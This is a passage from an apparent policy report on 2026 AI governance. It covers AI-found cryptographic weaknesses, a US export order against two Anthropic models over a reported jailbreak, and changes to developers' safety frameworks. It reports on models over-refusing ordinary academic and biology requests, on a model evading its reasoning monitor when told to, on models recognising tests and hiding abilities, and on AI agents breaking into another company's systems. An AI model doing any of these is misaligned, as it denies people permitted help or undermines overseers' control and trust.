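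The warnings revealed some information, because telling everyone to abandon certain methods suggests where the problem may lie. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and went further, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common family of methods, could be at risk, according to Ma. The 1960 leak about centrifuges had a similar effect, but in 2026 officials accepted the disclosure deliberately, because users can protect themselves only if they know they need to switch methods.

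### Why Anthropic published its lattice results

Anthropic had openly published different results on 30 November. They concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards, and include a theoretical attack that would need a large quantum computer. The timing misled people. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the NSA's advisory with the lattice papers, but Whitehouse and the two companies later made clear that the discoveries were unrelated.

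Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before release, and also shared them with the US government. The cryptographers, who belong to a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of the release. They concluded that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack matters in the long term because making lattice-based systems larger would add less security than experts had believed.

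Treating the two discoveries differently is easy to defend. Nobody can use the lattice result against current systems, and the world is still choosing which post-quantum methods to adopt, so engineers can take the published result into account. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods while developing standards based on more varied mathematics. Other researchers also had good reason to check the work, since some results strengthen confidence in a less structured type of lattice.

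Weaknesses in current systems are harder to handle openly. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and details published before the work is finished might help attackers more than defenders. Operators can switch to a different method without the details. This supports the companies' choice to withhold them if the replacement is free of the weakness, but outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for that.

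Publishing the lattice papers carried some risk too. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. If they do, critics may wish Anthropic had waited. For now the evidence favours publication, because engineers have time to adapt and publishing the papers does not make any recorded message readable.

### The dispute over slowing research

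Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Encryption earns trust when many people try to break it and fail, so fewer attempts would leave weaknesses undiscovered. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest disclosed with the article, but cryptographers have held a similar view for decades.

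The history of public-key encryption supports her second point, since American academics independently matched GCHQ's work within a few years. Differential cryptanalysis supports it less well, because the NSA and IBM kept that method out of public view for at least 16 years, which shows that secrecy can sometimes delay the spread of knowledge for a long time.

The NSA has not published a full case for caution, but its notice and reports of officials' concerns provide most of one. Spies could steal any new result, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would do so. The AI companies largely police their own security. In the notice, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Improving encryption later will not protect data they have already collected.

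A temporary pause would therefore help if it delayed a hostile government until more systems had been upgraded. It would do less harm than a permanent ban, and officials could end it once the urgent upgrades were complete. Goldwasser answers that adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. That weakens the case for a pause, but even a year's delay would protect some secrets. The value of a pause depends on how far behind the adversaries are, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

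The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that only it and a few companies understand could be useful to it. No public evidence suggests that it wanted the pause for this reason, and its emphatic public call to replace vulnerable systems would tend to reduce any such advantage, but people outside the arrangement cannot check its motives.

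*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by a Washington technology think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, grants that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears for academic research. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), he writes that AI models have begun refusing ordinary academic requests from his colleagues that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced sweeping new limits on the use of its models for cryptography.

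Grubbs sees a risk that the NSA will gain the control over independent research that it sought in the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can still publish whatever they discover without these models. But if the best work comes to depend on the models, a company could restrict a whole field by changing which questions its model answers. Davida could show reporters the order that silenced him, and officials had to defend it. But a researcher whose request is refused by a model may not know whether the government asked for the restriction, the company chose it, or the refusal was a mistake.

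## The 18-day export order on two AI models in June 2026

Almost six months before the cryptography warnings, US officials used export law to restrict two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic had similarly limited access to an earlier version of Mythos in April.

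A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary process for developers to consult the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence under a different law.

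### From the warning to the withdrawal

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and that officials spent the next day urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the problem was too narrow to be a serious danger.

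At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. In the letter and in public, officials said they were concerned that people could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities and that foreign military intelligence services might benefit.

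Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved institutions at more than 100. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could choose who received it. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

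The shutdown also affected users whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing, some of whom were defending their own networks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the shutdown showed allied governments they could lose access to the best American models within days.

### What officials said had changed

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said that appropriate safeguards were in place for the approved partners. Four days later he referred to the department's assessment of the risks the models "now presented". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, he also said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on the release of these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

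Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier the company had trained, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

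The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the earlier safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown, although strong safeguards can still have one important gap. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which change had persuaded officials.

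The new classifier can't have been the only reason for the withdrawal, because it was built for Fable 5 and Lutnick also lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's promises and its control over who had access probably mattered more. On 30 June the company was still coordinating with the government about which other partners could have the model, so officials kept some influence after the licence requirement ended. The withdrawal was therefore not strictly a reversal, because officials replaced a legal restriction with promises from Anthropic.

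### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One of them, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power.

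The other provision, in the export regulations, lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order relied on this provision to restrict even a programmer in Canada. Private letters of this general kind are fairly common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

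Lawyers also thought it was new to treat a model as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the item. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of a model's replies might count as technology, for instance if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. That would support controlling the dangerous replies, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest.

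An export control on the models' weights would have been easier to defend, but it would not have restricted ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request and receives an answer. It would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards.

To apply the order to customers, the department had to treat remote use as an export. But its Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked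 that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the department might make, that repeated access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign developer can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this with compiled software, the form of a program that computers run. The regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original source code from it. The comparison is a good one, and in any case a fear of bulk copying would justify limiting unusually heavy use better than banning every foreign user.

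The department's concern about foreign military intelligence was easier to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis.

### A real risk, a misunderstanding or political pressure

Officials say they responded to a real danger. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had no obvious reason to invent one. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed Amazon and five other companies had gained the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

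Anthropic's tests contradict this. The company reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software weaknesses that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, foreign spies could still get most of what the order blocked by using models that remained on sale. But the company was testing a claim against its own product, and its comparison covered only what Amazon had reported, when a more patient attacker might have got further.

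Unrestricted access to the best American models would certainly have been useful to a foreign intelligence service. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, that British and American testers published in July. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, run without their usual safeguards, succeeded six or seven times in ten. It remains unclear whether Amazon had found a way to get that level of ability or only something much weaker.

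Officials also thought that a China-linked group had used Mythos, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. This suspicion helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to get around Fable 5's safeguards. About two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls over a related matter, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the matter involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had not needed the threat to end the company's access. Anthropic said that officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the June order.

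On the day of the order, Anthropic attributed it to "a misunderstanding". In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The two sides may also have meant different things by a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks range from those that unlock one narrow behaviour to those that unlock almost everything, and the industry has no agreed scale of severity. Anthropic has since proposed one that would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker would need and how easily others could discover it.

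Officials reject this explanation and say Anthropic understood the warning and dismissed it. People close to the company say it never refused to fix anything. Nobody has published a record of the calls.

The evidence for political pressure starts earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March the government declared the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude at Anthropic might settle the matter if perfect safeguards were impossible.

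David Sacks, a Trump adviser, denied any link between the export order and the Pentagon dispute. The order's quick withdrawal gives his denial some support, since officials who wanted to punish the company could have kept it in force. In late August a federal judge ruled the supply chain designation illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic*. The judge found little to support the designation, writing that the "record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling makes suspicion about the June order more reasonable, but it concerned a different decision under different laws.

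These explanations can overlap. Most likely, Amazon found a real but limited problem, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic treated it as an emergency. Amazon's report or the security agency's assessment could overturn that view, but neither is public, and CAISI's results aren't public either. Four members of Congress from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what would persuade him to lift the order. They asked for answers by 26 June, but there appears to be no public reply.

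### How officials treated OpenAI

In the last week of June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

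| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Licence requirement, with penalties | Request |
| Who had access | Nobody for two weeks, then approved partners for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days, to the announced public launch on 9 July |
| How it ended | Written withdrawal | OpenAI's announcement |

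The similar treatment of a rival weakens the idea that officials were simply pursuing Anthropic, and suggests that they were acting on their own view of the danger, not the developer's. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its flagship version had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. The model had found flaws in web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

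Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. This may be because OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance, though Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 with the government and says it had explicit approval to release it. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could reproduce Amazon's findings, stayed on sale throughout.

OpenAI objected to making such limits permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote critics who saw an improvised licensing system without published criteria or a right of appeal. When OpenAI announced its public launch, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That accurately describes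 the executive order, but a company that had just watched its competitor lose two products might not have felt free to refuse.

### The lawsuit and the secret framework

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave up its restriction before the courts decided whether it was lawful.

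The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. Officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others but announced no agreements afterwards, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported.

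Publishing the tests could show attackers where to look, as with nuclear classification guides. But if the tests stay secret, a developer outside the meetings cannot tell whether its next model will cross the threshold. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

No public rule on exporting AI models appears to have followed by early December. Mayer Brown had suggested the bureau could publish a temporary control with technical limits, so that every developer would know which capabilities worried the government. Instead, the bureau issued a rule in November that repealed the old control on model weights. The same rule's limits on remote computing apply to chip shipments, so they do not depend on Lutnick's theory that using a system over the internet is an export.

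## What AI developers have named as dangerous, and what they later restricted

AI developers decided for themselves what was too dangerous to release long before the government's order of June 2026. The first well-known case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam, and phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

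Larger versions followed in May and August, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing it. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because two graduate students at Brown University had published a reproduction of it in August.

A staged release lets a developer watch how people use a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. Over nine months, GPT-2's staged release showed little sign of misuse, but perhaps only because the model wrote too poorly to be worth misusing. An international review of AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reports that people now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though there is little systematic data on how often. OpenAI had identified a real kind of harm, but the model it restricted was probably too weak to cause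 much of it.

### How the frameworks changed

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI published its own that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Eleven companies in all have followed Anthropic's example, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

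The table compares each company's first framework with a later edition, from July 2026 for Anthropic, April 2025 for OpenAI and September 2025 for Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Named at first | Dropped or demoted | Added | How thresholds moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; replication; radiological and nuclear weapons | Automated AI research; novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems | AI research: from matching an entry-level researcher to replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the pace of progress |
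| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion; model autonomy | Persuasion; radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, which moved to a research list | AI self-improvement as a separate category | Four risk levels became two, "high" and "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; machine-learning research | Autonomy as a separate category | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; deceptive AI; harmful manipulation | Separate levels for helping amateurs and experts with biology became one level for weapons of mass destruction |

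The first frameworks named 11 broad areas in total, counting each company's weapons entry as one. Six of them (55%) still had their own threshold in the later editions, less than three years on. The count rises to seven (64%) if OpenAI's self-improvement category is treated as a continuation of autonomy.

The companies disagreed most clearly about persuasion. Under OpenAI's first framework, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest would have been a critical risk. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, the second of four levels. In April 2025 it removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Anthropic had considered persuasion in its *Responsible Scaling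 Policy* (2024) but left it out as "not yet sufficiently understood". The three companies had access to much the same research, and no event since has shown which of them was right.

Anthropic (2023) guessed at the dangers of much stronger models and warned that these guesses were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". One guess was that a model might greatly speed up a hostile group's AI research, and a year later Anthropic adopted a threshold for AI research. It also relaxed its rule on autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2023, early signs of this ability were enough to require stronger safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that replication at that level did not justify them, and it made the threshold a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing.

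### What developers restricted

Developers restricted biology first. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers like those it later used on Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. All three first frameworks had named biological weapons, so the developers were restricting what they had said they would.

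Anthropic's treatment of hacking has been less consistent. Its 2023 framework listed cyberattacks alongside weapons, but the 2024 edition moved them to a list of capabilities that needed more study. The rewritten framework that took effect on 24 February 2026 had no threshold for them. On the same day, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Six weeks later, the company announced that it would restrict the model to organisations that maintain important software, largely because of these abilities.

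Anthropic explained in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's most conspicuous restriction therefore concerned a danger for which its own framework had no rule, and the July revision of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three months later, still had none. Anthropic had already listed "novel zero-day exploit chains", meaning attacks that combine several previously unknown flaws, as a danger in 2024. It suggested then that models capable of them be released in stages, but never made this a commitment.

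OpenAI kept cyberattacks in its framework throughout. It first treated a model as "high" risk for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the critical level for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

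OpenAI released Astra broadly two days later. It had delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised action, but acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring when researchers told it to try.

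Astra's release depended on a change OpenAI had made in 2025. Under its first framework, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. The later test, which Astra passed, requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, wording that leaves more room for judgment.

OpenAI had a formal threshold for hacking and Anthropic did not, but this did not make OpenAI stricter. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and waited two months before offering a comparable model, Fable 5, with filters. OpenAI's model had crossed the company's threshold, yet OpenAI released it broadly less than four weeks after its first public warning. The comparison is rough because OpenAI acted later, when it had months of experience with filters. It had also spent part of the summer improving security after its AI agents broke into another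 company's systems during a hacking test, an incident that did not involve Astra.

The newest restriction followed the encryption findings of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards against new attacks on cryptography, both to the models they sell and to those they use internally.

### Looser filters for biology

Developers have loosened restrictions too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. If a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a weaker model. The company knew this would frustrate doctors, students and scientists, but preferred a crude filter to delaying the model for weeks or months.

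On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, described harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so professional researchers cannot use the model for much of their work.

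The change corrected errors in the filter. Anthropic had not decided that biology was safer than it thought in June, and it still believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. The correction took two months, whereas officials took nine years to remove *Brucella* from the pathogen list. An 85% fall in blocked questions does not mean 85% less protection, because most of those questions were probably harmless. But Anthropic said only that the new filter would "generally" catch harmful and dual-use requests. It gave no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new filter misses more of them than the old one did.

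Commercial pressure may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in early September that customers had complained about refusals and that both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had just released updated models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios repeated the 85% figure for medical and biology questions and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models confirms that the public version still has extra safeguards in both areas.

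### Two ways to count coverage

Anthropic's coverage rate is the easiest to calculate because the company has published dated editions of its framework and described many of its restrictions. Fable 5's filters screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Together with the other restrictions described above, that gives seven fairly specific kinds of help that Anthropic restricted between May 2025 and December 2026:

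- making known chemical or biological weapons
- virology research
- toxicology research
- molecular design
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws
- engineering AI models
- developing new attacks on widely used cryptography

In the table below, the broad count includes an item if it falls under any heading in the framework. The specific count includes it only if the framework described that ability.

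| Edition of Anthropic's framework | Broad coverage | Specific coverage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, thresholds only | 6/7 = 86% | 1/7 = 14% |
| September 2023, with guesses about stronger models | 7/7 = 100% | 2/7 = 29% |
| October 2024, thresholds only | 5/7 = 71% | 2/7 = 29% |
| October 2024, with the list for further study | 7/7 = 100% | 3/7 = 43% |
| July 2026, thresholds only | 5/7 = 71% | 2/7 = 29% |

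Seven items are too few for precise percentages, and some of the choices are debatable. Treating the three biology subjects as one would raise the lowest specific figure from 14% to 20%. Counting AI engineering as foreseen is generous, because the concern in the frameworks was models that do research by themselves, while the filter blocks people who ask for help with research. But no reasonable recount would eliminate the difference between the two columns.

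The gap arises because choosing the broad headings was much easier than knowing which requests a filter would have to stop. Governments had worried about biological weapons and hacking for decades, and anyone listing the possible dangers of a very capable machine in 2023 would have included both. But an engineer cannot tell from the heading "biological weapons" whether to block a question about snake venom, which scientists studied to develop a common drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic worked out many of those boundaries only after Fable 5 was in use.

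The fall in broad coverage after 2023 is entirely due to cyberattacks, whose threshold was removed before models became good at them. Revising a framework can therefore make it a worse guide to later restrictions.

OpenAI anticipated the danger from hacking better. Its first framework defined the critical level in terms of attacks on previously unknown flaws, almost three years before Astra reached that level. A developer can sometimes describe a future danger precisely, at least when human experts already have the skill and the open question is when a model will match them. Cryptography was harder to anticipate. The companies' models found weaknesses that human specialists had apparently missed, and none of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework mentions cryptography.

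### When models outgrow the tests

A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. Simple tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens will not help someone much in making a weapon, but neither might one that answers them all, because laboratory work requires practical skills that a written test does not measure.

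Anthropic (2026), the company's explanation of its rewritten framework, describes a "zone of ambiguity" that its models reached some time ago in biology. They pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

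Tests of AI research and hacking have had similar problems. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. To judge whether the model was speeding up AI research, Anthropic relied more on trends in past performance, which it calls "highly noisy", and on its staff's impressions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking that version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

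Harder tests can still be informative. Anthropic removed Mythos Preview's safeguards and asked people with doctorates in biology to use it to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Every plan they produced had critical shortcomings, while leading experts could consistently produce largely workable ones. This test gives better evidence about danger than a quiz, but it depends on a few people's judgment of what would work, and a company cannot easily repeat it for every new model.

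Choosing a pass mark is hard even when a test still separates weak models from strong ones. Anthropic once set its limit for autonomous replication at passing half of a list of tasks, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, objected that it is hard to say what such a score means for the risk to society. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

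### Revision by design, or when a commitment binds

Developers present frequent revision as a strength. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that any attempt to define every future danger level at once "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and promised to define one level at a time and record its changes. It has since published nine versions in under three years, each with a short explanation. Government agencies have often left outdated rules in force for much longer.

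Some of these revisions followed from evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that many models already met a literal reading of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, since almost any good model makes a team of experts more productive. The next month it rewrote the threshold to depend on whether a model could replace the rare specialists such a project would need. It also lowered the harm required from far more damage than COVID-19 caused to a comparable amount. Because this second change makes the threshold easier to meet, it is hard to call the new version simply weaker.

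Critics of voluntary frameworks argue that companies revise their commitments when keeping them becomes burdensome. The timing of several of Anthropic's changes supports this view. The company had promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before it trained a model that needed the third. It dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before it first applied the third level. Eight days before applying that level, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026), the company's log of revisions, also records that by 10 February 2026 the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The company replaced that threshold two weeks later, when it rewrote the framework.

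Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that terrorists were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model through an employee. The rewrite also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which the company believes several of its earlier models would have met. Poor timing does not make these reasons wrong, but a company is most likely to notice flaws in a rule when the rule is about to restrict it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed the rule to fix the flaws or to avoid the restriction.

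The February 2026 rewrite also changed how Anthropic would respond to a danger. In 2023 the company had committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it had refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as a reason to relax. Under the new framework, it commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its main competitors are taking strong precautions. It may now argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create, although its board must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument.

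Anthropic said that some of its higher standards might be impossible for one company to meet, that governments had moved slowly, and that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. It did not claim that the dangers had shrunk. GovAI's reviewers thought that, on balance, being honest about these constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. That is a reasonable defence of candour, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' point, because the original commitment was valuable only if it would hold under competition.

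The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it withheld Mythos Preview when no rule required it to, and adopted its stronger biology safeguards while still unsure whether its models needed them. Anthropic also credits the framework with pushing it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. So a weaker written commitment has not always led to weaker conduct, although customers and governments cannot rely on voluntary restraint as they could on a firm rule.

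Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organisation ordinarily decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept. They find that AI developers often depart from such established methods, partly because scientific understanding changes so quickly. A developer could keep up with the science and still hold to the level of risk it accepted by revising its descriptions of danger freely while making it harder to weaken the required response. Anthropic uses the same procedure for both kinds of change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

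## Removing a capability from a model: what must be decided before training

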